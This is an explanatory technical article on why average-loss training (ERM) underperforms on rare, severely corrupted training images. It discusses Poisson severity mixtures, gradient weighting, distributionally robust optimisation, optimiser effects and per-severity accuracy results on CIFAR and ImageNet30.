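# Why training on average loss fails on rare, severely corrupted examples

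## Average-loss training and rare severe corruption

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. It adjusts the model to make its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, as small as possible over a collection of examples. Suppose most of the examples are clean or lightly damaged photographs, and a very small number are ruined by noise, blur, heavy compression or snow. A model can then reach a low average loss and still get many of the ruined photographs wrong, because there are too few of them to learn from. Their errors also have little effect on the average, so the failure is easy to miss when the average is the only measure used.

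### What ERM minimises

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an image and returns a probability for each possible class. Training it requires a *training set*, a list of n examples that each pair an input x (a photograph) with a label y (the word "frog"). It also requires a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the model's answer is on a single example. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. On a photograph of a frog, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave "frog" a probability of 90 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent.

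ERM picks the parameters θ with the smallest plain average of these losses:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model and ℓ is the loss. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, whatever its condition. "Vanilla" ERM means this formula without reweighting.

The goal is to minimise the *risk*, the expected loss on new examples, but nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution that the examples come from. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over the training set instead. By the law of large numbers, the average loss of a fixed model over many independent examples is close to its expected loss. A model chosen because it fits those examples needs a stronger version of the law, one that holds for all the candidate models at once. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning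 Theory* treats ERM on this basis as a general principle of learning.

Minimizing average training loss is a good principle, but a small training loss is evidence only about the average loss on future inputs that come in the same mixture as the training inputs. If one training image in three hundred is severely damaged, a small average is evidence about the average loss on future images damaged at the same rate. It is compatible with almost any result on the damaged images.

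### Damaged inputs and wrong labels

Training data can be corrupted in two ways that are easy to confuse. A photograph of a frog taken through a fogged lens but correctly labeled "frog" is an example of *input corruption*. A sharp photograph of a frog mislabeled "toad" is an example of *label corruption*, or label noise. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of robustness in computer vision, makes the same distinction. It describes label noise as a mistake in the recorded answer, and common corruptions as visible distortions introduced while collecting or transmitting the image.

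The fogged frog illustrates how ERM fails on rare, severely corrupted examples. Its label is correct, so we want the model to learn more from it than it does. We want the model to learn less from the mislabelled frog, but both examples can produce a high loss. This is a problem for any method that prioritizes high-loss examples during training.

The formal definition of robustness to corruption has the unchanged label built into it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

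$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

We draw an image x with its label y, damage the image with a corruption c drawn from a set C, and measure how often the classifier still returns y. The corruption changes only x and does not depend on the classifier. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change that an attacker chooses to fool a particular model.

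In a benchmark, the two kinds of corruption are clearly separate because the images are damaged after they are labelled. The label describes the original photograph, so it stays correct even when the damaged version is unrecognisable. Outside a benchmark, the annotator may have only the damaged photograph to go on. Wang and colleagues note that some images are too ambiguous for even expert annotators to classify, and badly damaged images seem likely to be overrepresented among these.

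### The five-level scale

Researchers who study corruption mostly take their idea of "severe" from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who built ImageNet-C by algorithmically corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used fifteen types of corruption, grouped under noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five strengths, which makes 75 corruptions in all. The strengths, which they describe as running "from negligible to pulverizing", are numbered 1 to 5 and called *severity levels*. Adding 0 for the clean image gives a six-step scale. The *severe subset* of a training or test set is the handful of examples on the top steps.

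The scale is still in everyday use. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the same five levels and tests models at each one on random subsets of 100,000 images. (It counts nineteen corruptions instead of fifteen; Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types for validation, and later work often folds them in.)

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C for testing only. They discourage researchers from training on its corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. Used as intended, ImageNet-C measures how well a model handles corruptions that were absent from its training data. Rare severe corruption is a different problem because the training set does contain severely damaged images, with correct labels, and the complaint is that average-loss training makes poor use of them.

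Corruption levels are ranks, so the steps between them need not be equal. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used three standard image-similarity metrics to measure how far each level moves an image from its clean original. The levels were unevenly spaced within a single type of corruption, and for some types the measured damage did not rise steadily with the level. The levels also mean different things in two implementations that are both called "Gaussian blur". "Level 3" is therefore much less meaningful across corruption types than within one implementation of one type.

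A model's errors are uneven in the same way. *SwordBench* (2026) measures how much each corruption lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text. Gaussian noise noticeably lowers it from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4. *SwordBench* excludes level 5 from its evaluation on the grounds that such strong damage often hides the object. If so, some level-5 errors are unavoidable and are not caused by training on average loss.

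*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early account of the benchmark, warns that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones. Many experiments on corruption use images this small because training on them takes little compute.

### A model of scarcity

ImageNet-C specifies how strong each corruption level is but not how common it is, and ERM depends on how common each level is. The usual benchmark score sums a model's errors over the five levels with equal weights. This is convenient for scoring, but the weights don't estimate how often each level occurs in the world.

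Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, fill the gap with an explicit model. They also state the failure in so many words: vanilla ERM can reach "satisfactory averaged accuracy on the whole training set" and still make large errors on the severely corrupted images, because those are so few. (They expect the large errors already on the training images. That part deserves some caution, since an overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, may fit the severe images too and fail only on new ones.)

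Their model says that the severity s of a training image follows a Poisson distribution, the textbook law for the number of independent events in a fixed interval:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{s}}{s!}$$

The parameter λ is the mean, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. The formula then reduces to 0.368 divided by s!, so a clean image (s = 0) is 5! = 120 times as common as a level-5 image.

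The table uses the law to convert shares into counts for a set of 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Severity level | Share of images | Images in 50,000 | Images per class (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 36.8% | 18,394 | 1,839 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 18,394 | 1,839 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 9,197 | 920 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 3,066 | 307 |
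| 4 | 1.5% | 766 | 77 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 153 | 15 |

(The law puts a further 30 images or so beyond level 5, where the scale has no step.)

A model has only about fifteen level-5 images of frogs from which to learn what a frog looks like under the strongest damage, compared with more than 1,800 clean ones. If severity is drawn independently for each image, the number of level-5 images per class has a standard deviation of about 4, so one class may have ten and another twenty. Huang and colleagues also use CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so a set of 50,000 images would have only one or two level-5 examples per class.

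The upper rows are less realistic. With λ = 1, level 1 is exactly as common as level 0, and 63 per cent of the images have at least some damage. That would be unusual in an ordinary photo collection, and it doesn't fit well with the motivating example, in which clean images are abundant and each further level of damage is rarer than the last. This matters little for the argument about the severe subset, because levels 0 and 1 are both easy compared with level 5. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy with this mixture falls towards the rarer levels, but the rarest images are also the most damaged, so the fall alone doesn't show how much of it is due to rarity and how much to damage.

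### Does the Poisson law come from physics?

The name "photon-limited corruptions" suggests that it does. The Poisson distribution really does govern light. A pixel in a camera counts photons, and photons arrive at random moments, so the count fluctuates even under perfectly steady light. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) gives the rule: if a pixel collects N photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N. Photographers and engineers call this fluctuation shot noise. *Instrument-limited pixel-level SNR bounds from optical throughput* (2025) writes out what it means for image quality when shot noise is the main source of noise:

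$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

A pixel that collects more light has a higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which makes the picture cleaner. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an SNR of 100, so its reading varies by about 1 per cent. With only 25 photons, the SNR falls to 5 and the reading varies by 20 per cent.

Huang and colleagues describe small "corruption photons" reaching the sensor, and write that "More photons are captured, and severer corruption would be applied to the image." In the imaging literature, "photon-limited" means something close to the opposite. *Structured Kernel Estimation for Photon-Limited Deconvolution* (2023) uses the term for scenes in which Poisson noise outweighs the other noise in the measurement, and states that measurements get noisier as fewer photons arrive. Its experiments cover photon levels from 10 to 40, where shot noise alone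 would limit the SNR to between about 3 and 6. Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020), in *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, explain that classification also becomes difficult in dark scenes because noise swamps the signal. They needed a photon-counting sensor and a special training scheme to classify images at one photon per pixel or lower.

Huang and colleagues seem to mean "photon" figuratively, since they say that a change of platform, a redistribution or a transmission can each trigger one. On this reading, a photon is a small event that damages an image file, and severity is the number of such events. A Poisson distribution is then a sensible first guess for severity, provided the events are independent and each adds about the same amount of damage.

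This is still only a guess, and it fits some corruptions much better than others. An image that people forward and recompress many times picks up damage in separate steps. Snow, which Huang and colleagues also test, doesn't work that way. A snowstorm spoils every picture the camera takes that afternoon, so the damage is not independent from one image to the next. The uneven spacing that Becker and colleagues measured is also a problem, because level 4 of the benchmark is not level 1 applied four times. For shot noise, which Huang and colleagues also test, a higher severity level has to mean less light.

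The two laws also describe different counts. The physical law describes how photon counts vary at a pixel. It doesn't determine how many of the 50,000 photographs were taken in the dark, which depends on who took them, where, and which ones they threw away.

The share of severely corrupted images depends heavily on the mean of the Poisson distribution, which Huang and colleagues assume to be 1 rather than estimate from real photographs. With a mean of 2, the same 50,000 images would include about 1,800 at level 5, or 180 per class, which would be hard to call extremely scarce. With a mean of 0.5, there would be about eight, and some classes would probably have none.

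## How averaging discounts the severe subset

The shares of the severity levels, whatever they are in reality, enter ERM in only one place. Sort the training images by severity level. Let $p_s$ be the share of images at level s, and let $L_s(\theta)$ be the mean loss on those images for a model with parameters θ. The average loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s} p_s\,L_s(\theta)$$

This is the ERM formula with its terms collected by level, so it involves no approximation. Training lowers the average by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient splits up in the same way:

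$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{s} p_s\,\nabla L_s(\theta)$$

Each corruption level contributes its mean gradient, multiplied by its share of the training set, to the gradient of the average loss. In Huang and colleagues' Poisson mixture, clean images make up 36.8 per cent of the training set and level-5 images 0.3 per cent. If the two mean gradients are equal in magnitude, the clean images contribute 120 times as much.

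The same weighting applies to error rates. If two models differ only on level 5, where one gets every image right and the other gets every image wrong, their average errors differ by 0.3 percentage points. Cutting the error on clean images by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.37 points, which is more than the reduction from correcting every image at level 5.

### How far a high loss makes up for a small share

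In practice the imbalance is usually smaller than 120 to 1, because models tend to do worse on level-5 images, and an image the model gets badly wrong influences training more than one it gets right.

How strongly an example pulls on the model during training depends on the loss function. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. With the logarithmic loss, an example pulls on the correct class's score with strength 1 − q, the size of the loss's slope with respect to that score, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A clean frog image with q = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and a pull of 0.1. A ruined frog image with q = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and a pull of 0.99. The ruined image's loss is 44 times as high, but its pull is only about ten times as strong. The pull can't exceed 1 however wrong the model is, so a high loss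 can make up for an example's rarity only to a limited extent.

With these figures the clean images still pull about twelve times as hard as the level-5 images. The two sides balance once the model gives clean images a probability of about 99.2 per cent, because 1 − q is then 120 times smaller for a clean image than for a ruined one. Large networks often do become that confident on their clean training images, so the severe images can come to dominate late in training. A smaller model, or one whose training stops early, may never get there. (This is a rough count. It ignores how strongly each image's scores respond to the parameters, and it ignores the fact that the pulls of different images partly cancel.)

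The other levels also affect level 5, because all the levels share one set of parameters. After a small step of size η, the mean loss on level 5 changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_5 \approx -\eta\Big(p_5\,\lVert\nabla L_5\rVert^2 + \sum_{s\neq 5} p_s\,\nabla L_5\cdot\nabla L_s\Big)$$

The first term is level 5's own contribution, which always lowers the level-5 loss but has a weight of only 0.3 per cent. The remaining terms carry the other 99.7 per cent and can either raise or lower that loss. For example, training on level 4 lowers the level-5 loss if the gradients for the two levels point in roughly the same direction, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. The gradients probably agree early in training, since much of what distinguishes a frog from a truck is useful on any photograph. Level 5's small weight does the most damage later, if lowering the loss at different levels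 comes to require different changes to the same parameters.

### An example with one parameter

The smallest possible model has a single parameter w. Suppose the loss on clean images is w² and the loss on severe images is (w − 1)². The clean images are best served by w = 0, the severe ones by w = 1. Severe images make up 1 per cent of the training set, so the average loss is

$$0.99\,w^2 + 0.01\,(w-1)^2$$

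The slope of the average squared loss is 2w − 0.02, which is zero at w = 0.01. At that point, the slope is −1.98 for each severe image and 0.02 for each clean one. Each severe image therefore has 99 times the influence of a clean one, but there are 99 clean images for every severe one, so their effects cancel. The squared loss has no upper limit on its slope, so it gives poorly fitted examples more influence than the logarithmic loss does, yet the parameter still moves only a hundredth of the way towards the value that best fits the severe images.

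| w | Clean loss | Severe loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 (lowest average) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 (lowest worst loss) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Setting w = 0.5 minimizes the larger of the two losses, making both equal to 0.25, but it multiplies the average loss by 25.

If a share p of the images is severely corrupted, the average loss is lowest at w = p. The severe loss there is (1 − p)², and the average is p(1 − p). As p shrinks towards zero, the average falls towards zero while the severe loss rises towards 1, its value for a model trained with no severe images.

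The value w = 0.01 minimises the average loss, so more training would not change it. Any failure would lie in the objective rather than the optimisation, and whether the objective is wrong depends on what the model is for. For someone who expects 1 per cent of future images to be severe and minds every unit of loss equally, w = 0.01 is the best choice. The compromise at w = 0.5 gives a lower average loss than w = 0.01 only if severe images make up more than about a quarter of those the model is used on.

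The table also shows a compromise between the two extremes. Moving from w = 0.01 to w = 0.1 lowers the severe loss by 0.17 and raises the clean loss by only 0.01, because the clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum. The last part of the increase to w = 0.5 raises the clean loss much more for the same reduction in severe loss.

This result depends on the model having only one parameter. Suppose it has two, w for clean images and v for severe ones, and can distinguish the two kinds of image. The average loss becomes 0.99w² + 0.01(v − 1)², and its minimum is at w = 0 and v = 1, where both losses are zero. This minimum is the same for any nonzero share of severe images. So average and worst loss conflict only when the model cannot minimise the loss on both groups at once. An overparameterised model that fits every training image has no such conflict on its training set.

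It isn't obvious in advance which case an image classifier falls into. The texture of a frog's skin may be a good clue in a clean photograph but useless under heavy noise, where the outline is more reliable. A model with enough capacity to use both clues, and some way to estimate how corrupted the image is, can switch between them, but a very small model may have to rely on one.

### Linear classifiers that cannot serve both groups

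A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line (or a flat surface in higher dimensions), which is often too simple to fit two groups well at once. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give an example with a majority group and a minority group that each contain two classes. A linear classifier that minimises the average loss correctly classifies 97 per cent of the majority and 58 per cent of the minority.

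They then train the same kind of classifier by *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of the loss on the training mixture. The set here consists of the two groups, so the objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{k}\; C_k(w)$$

where $C_k(w)$ is the expected loss on group k. The majority drops to 83 per cent and the minority rises to 82. The minority has gained 24 points and the majority has lost 14, which means that the average-loss solution has the higher overall accuracy whenever the minority makes up less than about 37 per cent of the data. At the shares typical of severe corruption, nobody looking at overall accuracy alone would prefer the second classifier.

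The exchange can be much worse than that. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, generated synthetic data with 80 per cent of the examples in one group and 20 per cent in the other. A straight boundary can separate the classes within either group, but no straight boundary can do it for both together. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, over thirty rounds in which the data shifted slightly in response to each new model. With the smallest shift they report, average-loss training ended at 89.3 per cent accuracy on the majority and 54.0 per cent on the minority, which is not far above a coin toss. DRO ended at 68.7 and 67.0 per cent. It brought the minority up by 13 points and took more than 20 from the majority, and accuracy over all the data fell from 83.4 to 68.4 per cent.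 (Their version of DRO doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It considers every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, which in effect gives more weight to the examples with high loss.)

Both data sets are artificial and were built to contain the conflict. They show that the mechanism of the one-parameter example also occurs in an ordinary classifier, but not how often real corrupted images produce it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) come closer to practice in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They say that methods that optimise the average commonly do badly on hard inputs and on minority groups. In several of their experiments, DRO improved performance on hard inputs but made average performance moderately worse. They expect average performance to fall only slightly when very large losses are extremely rare. It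 is not clear that this applies to a training set in which a few images in a thousand have forty times the typical loss.

### The worst case as an average over another mixture

DRO sounds like a complete break with averaging, but for the most part it isn't one. Słowik and Bottou prove that a solution of a DRO problem is also a stationary point of an ordinary average loss, taken over a different mixture of the same groups. (A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or neither.)

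Their Theorem 1 takes a finite set of distributions, which could be the six severity levels, and assumes that the expected loss on each is differentiable. If $w^*$ is a local minimum of the worst loss, then there are weights $\lambda_k$, none of them negative and together summing to one, such that

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k\,\nabla C_k(w^*) = 0$$

This is the condition for a stationary point of the average loss, with λ in place of the shares p.

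No direction from $w^*$ lowers the losses on all the levels at once, because a small step in that direction would lower the largest loss, and $w^*$ is a local minimum of the worst loss. The set of all weighted averages of the gradients of these losses at $w^*$ is called their convex hull. If the hull didn't contain the origin, it would have a nearest point to the origin, u, and every gradient would have a positive component along u. A small step along −u would then lower all the losses at once, which we have just ruled out. So the hull contains the origin, which means that some weighted average of the gradients is zero.

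The one-parameter example illustrates the theorem. At w = 0.5, the clean loss has slope 1 and the severe loss has slope −1, so the slopes cancel when the two losses are weighted equally. If half the training examples were severe, ERM would therefore give w = 0.5 without a worst-case objective.

Equal weights are right in this example only because the example is symmetric. If the severe images are harder, with a loss of 4(w − 1)², the two losses are equal at w = 2/3, where both are 0.44. The slopes there are 4/3 and −8/3, so the weights that cancel them are two thirds for the clean images and one third for the severe ones. The harder group needs the smaller weight because each of its examples contributes a larger gradient. We could not have determined these weights from the training set before solving the problem. Słowik and Bottou conclude more generally that the right mixture depends on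 the losses, the choice of groups, and any allowance made for harder groups.

Conversely, any local minimum of an average loss is also a solution of some DRO problem, namely the one where the allowance subtracted from each group's loss equals that group's loss at the minimum. In the one-parameter example, w = 0.01 is the worst-case optimum if a loss of 0.98 is acceptable on severe examples but a loss above 0.0001 is unacceptable on clean ones. Few people would choose those allowances deliberately, but training on the plain average amounts to accepting them.

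### Where reweighting cannot follow

Theorem 1 promises only a stationary point. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, as in the example), every stationary point is a global minimum, so training on the right mixture is equivalent to solving the DRO problem. The losses of neural networks aren't convex. Słowik and Bottou give a counterexample with two groups and one parameter:

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \varepsilon w^2$$

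The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, and ε is a very small positive number that keeps w finite. Near w = 0, increasing w raises the first loss and decreasing it raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. The slopes there cancel when weighted equally, as the theorem requires.

But w = 0 is a local *maximum* of the equally weighted average. Both curves bend downwards there, so a move to either side reduces one group's loss by more than it increases the other's. At w = 3, for example, the first loss is close to 1 and the second close to −1, so the average is close to zero. If gradient descent on the average starts near w = 0 but not exactly on it, it moves away and leaves one group with a high loss. Changing the weights doesn't help, because with unequal weights w = 0 isn't a stationary point.

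Averaging discounts the severe subset because the loss curve is flat at its ends. Once the loss on a group is near its ceiling, doing worse on that group barely raises the average, so a model can lower its average loss by sacrificing that group for small gains on others. The error rate behaves the same way, because a misclassified image counts as one error however far off the prediction is.

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much for large networks, because training tends to follow paths on which the loss curves upwards or hardly at all. Where every group's loss curves upwards, so does any mixture of them. They say that the point needs more evidence and a formal framework. Their expectation is reasonable for models with plenty of spare capacity, but less safe for the small models in which the conflict between groups arises.

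### How slowly gradient descent fits rare examples

A group's share of the training data affects both where training ends up and how fast it gets there. The effect on speed remains even when the model is large enough to do well on every group.

The first suspicion falls on batches. Training rarely computes the gradient over the whole training set. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Take batches of 128 images, a common size, and a level-5 share of 0.3 per cent. The probability that a batch contains no level-5 image is

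$$(1-0.003)^{128} \approx 0.68$$

About two in three batches contain no level-5 images, so they provide no information about that level. If the images are spread evenly over ten classes, a level-5 image of a frog appears in roughly one batch in 26.

Level 5 has the same mean pull on the model with batches as without them, even though some batches contain no level-5 image. When a batch does contain one, that image makes up 1/128 of it, or 0.8 per cent. This is more than level 5's share of the training set, and over many batches the excess offsets the batches that have none. Huang and colleagues also train with momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients. With their setting of 0.9, the average reaches back about ten batches, and only about 2 per cent of runs of ten batches contain no level-5 image. They make 200 passes over the training set, so the model trains on each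 level-5 image 200 times.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested the suspicion directly, for rare classes instead of rare severity levels. They trained several smaller models with the full training set at every step, so that no rare example was ever absent. Gradient descent still fitted the rare classes slowly. Missing batches therefore can't be the main explanation, and a simple model shows what is. Give each class k its own parameter $w_k$, with loss $w_k^2/2$ and share $\pi_k$. After t steps of size α on the average loss,

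$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

Each step shrinks the remaining distance for a class by a fraction proportional to that class's share. A larger step size would speed up training on the rare classes, but a step size above about $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the share of the most common class, makes training on that class unstable.

The same formula applies to severity levels if we give each level its own parameter, as in the two-parameter version of the earlier example. With the largest safe step size, the parameter for clean images reaches its optimum in one step. The parameter for level-5 images, whose share is 1/120 as large, needs 83 steps to get halfway and about 550 to cover 99 per cent of the distance. Real networks need far more than one step even for clean images, so the ratio is more informative than the counts.

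Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version for a linear classifier with the logarithmic loss. Their setting is idealised: all the examples of a class are identical, and different classes have nothing in common. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss on class k after time t is proportional to $1/(\pi_k t)$, where $\pi_k$ is the fraction of examples in class k. A class that is 120 times as rare therefore takes 120 times as long to reach the same loss.

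Their experiments show the effect in neural networks. In one, they started with the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, which have about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying existing images and adding a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, although it had no trouble when the data contained only the original ten. In another, they trained an image network on two subsets of ImageNet, one with equal classes and one in which the k-th most common class had a share proportional to 1/k. SGD fell behind only on the second.

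SGD fell behind Adam, a standard optimiser for training language models. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. If those gradients are small only because the examples that depend on the parameter are rare, the division cancels the effect of the examples' small share of the data. *Sign descent*, Adam's simplest relative, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. In the idealised setting, its loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the share. Kunstner and colleagues tested the changes to SGD separately and found that switching to signs helped more with rare classes than adding momentum or rescaling the whole gradient did. Giving the rare classes a higher weight in the loss also improved SGD, though it changes the objective.

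It is uncertain how much of what holds for rare classes also holds for severe corruption. A rare class has its own output parameters, and only examples of that class push them in the right direction. A level-5 frog image shares its label with 1,800 clean frog images, so whatever the model learns from the clean images that still applies after corruption helps it classify the corrupted one. The model should therefore fit rare severity levels faster than equally rare classes, although clean images don't help with the part of the task that is specific to corrupted images.

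Adam does not resolve a conflict between groups either. With a single parameter, it can rescale only one gradient, which already combines the contributions of both groups. If the one-parameter example starts at w = 0.5, the slope of the average loss is 0.98, nearly all of it from the clean images, so sign descent moves back towards w = 0.01, as ordinary gradient descent does. Adam can help only to the extent that the severe images depend on parameters that the clean images do not affect.

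Slow fitting is also harder to notice on severely corrupted images than on rare words. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so a model that learns them slowly has a visibly poor average loss, which is how people noticed Adam's advantage. The level-5 images are only 0.3 per cent of the data, so their loss could stay at its initial value throughout training and barely affect the average. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues' expectation that ERM makes large errors on the severe training images themselves. Even a large model may not have fitted those images by the time the average loss levels off and someone stops training.

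Kunstner and colleagues concentrate on training loss and caution that good progress on a class with few examples may be overfitting. In their language model, validation loss followed a similar pattern to training loss, but a model can memorise fifteen severely corrupted photographs of frogs much more easily than a body of text.

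## Errors at each severity level in a controlled experiment

Severe images make up a small share of the average loss, which is a reason to expect poor results on them. Huang and colleagues measured how poor by training image classifiers with vanilla ERM on their Poisson mixture of severity levels, then testing each classifier on every level separately.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet30, a set of thirty classes from ImageNet. The main experiments corrupted the images with Gaussian noise or JPEG compression, and the appendix added snow and shot noise, all at Hendrycks and Dietterich's five severity levels. Each classifier was trained and tested on the same type of corruption, so the experiments tested only the effect of how common each severity level was in training.

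The classifier is a Wide ResNet-28-2, an image network with 28 layers that are twice as wide as in the standard design. Huang and colleagues trained it with SGD at a learning rate (step size) of 0.03. They repeated every experiment three times and reported the mean accuracy.

Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, re-ran the experiment from the published code and describe some details that Huang and colleagues leave out. The code keeps part of the data for validation and trains on 79.9 per cent of the CIFAR images, or about 40,000 of the 50,000. The severity draw also stops at 5, so the few images that the Poisson law would put beyond the scale become level-5 images. This raises the level-5 share from 0.31 to 0.37 per cent. The two details nearly cancel, leaving about 146 level-5 training images instead of the 153 calculated earlier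 for the full set. (The code also divides the learning rate by five at three points in training, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the numbers.)

### Accuracy under ERM

The table gives the mean test accuracy of the ERM classifiers, in per cent. The last column is the difference between level 0 and level 5.

| Data set | Corruption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
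| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 90.9 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 91.0 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Snow | 90.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shot noise | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 68.2 | 64.8 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | JPEG | 64.7 | 62.8 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 14.1 |
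| CIFAR-100 | Snow | 67.7 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shot noise | 67.6 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 47.3 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet30 | Gaussian noise | 87.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet30 | JPEG | 86.8 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet30 | Snow | 86.7 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet30 | Shot noise | 86.9 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 64.6 | 22.3 |

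Accuracy is lower at level 5 than at level 0 in every row. On ImageNet30 with Gaussian noise, the error rate rises from 12.5 per cent on clean images to 34.7 per cent at level 5. On CIFAR-10 with the same noise, it rises from 9.1 to 21.2 per cent.

These failures are serious but not total. The classifier labels 78.8 per cent of the noisiest images (level 5) correctly after training on about fifteen of them per class, whereas guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. Most of what it uses to classify these images must come from the thousands of cleaner ones.

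The spread between runs is hard to interpret because the unit is unclear. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 for these accuracies. If the unit is percentage points, as in the rest of their table, 0.01 corresponds to a single image in a test set of 10,000, and independently trained networks almost never agree that closely. The standard deviations may instead be fractions, equal to 1 to 4 percentage points. In that case, the falls of 8 to 22 points would still be meaningful, but a difference of a point or two between neighbouring levels would not mean much.

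### Three ways to summarise the errors

Let $e_s$ be the error rate at severity level s and $p_s$ the share of that level in the training mixture. There are three common ways to reduce the six error rates to one number:

$$E_{\text{average}} = \sum_{s=0}^{5} p_s\,e_s, \qquad E_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=0}^{5} e_s, \qquad E_{\text{worst}} = \max_{s}\, e_s$$

The *average error* is the error rate on new images with the same mix of severity levels as the training data. The *equal-weight average* weights all six levels equally, however rare they are. Holland and Hamada call it the balanced error and treat it as the natural goal of the experiment, since Huang and colleagues report each level separately. The *worst-severity error* is the classifier's highest error rate at any single level.

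Huang and colleagues don't report any of the three, but we can calculate them from the table. Here are the results for ImageNet30, given as accuracies for easy comparison with the rows above. We calculated the averages from the published figures, with the Poisson shares rescaled to sum to one.

| Corruption (ImageNet30) | Weighted by training share | Levels weighted equally | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
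| Gaussian noise | 84.4 | 77.8 | 65.3 |
| JPEG | 85.2 | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| Snow | 85.0 | 81.2 | 75.3 |
| Shot noise | 84.8 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

The four classifiers differ by less than a point in the first column, but their accuracy at the worst level ranges from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent. Average accuracy is therefore almost useless for choosing among them when severe corruption matters.

If the Gaussian-noise classifier got every level-5 image wrong, its share-weighted accuracy would fall from 84.4 to 84.2 per cent, a drop easily mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. Its equal-weight accuracy would fall by almost 11 points, and its worst-level accuracy would be zero. Out of 10,000 images with severity levels in the training proportions, the actual classifier gets about 1,560 wrong, and only about 11 of those are level-5 images.

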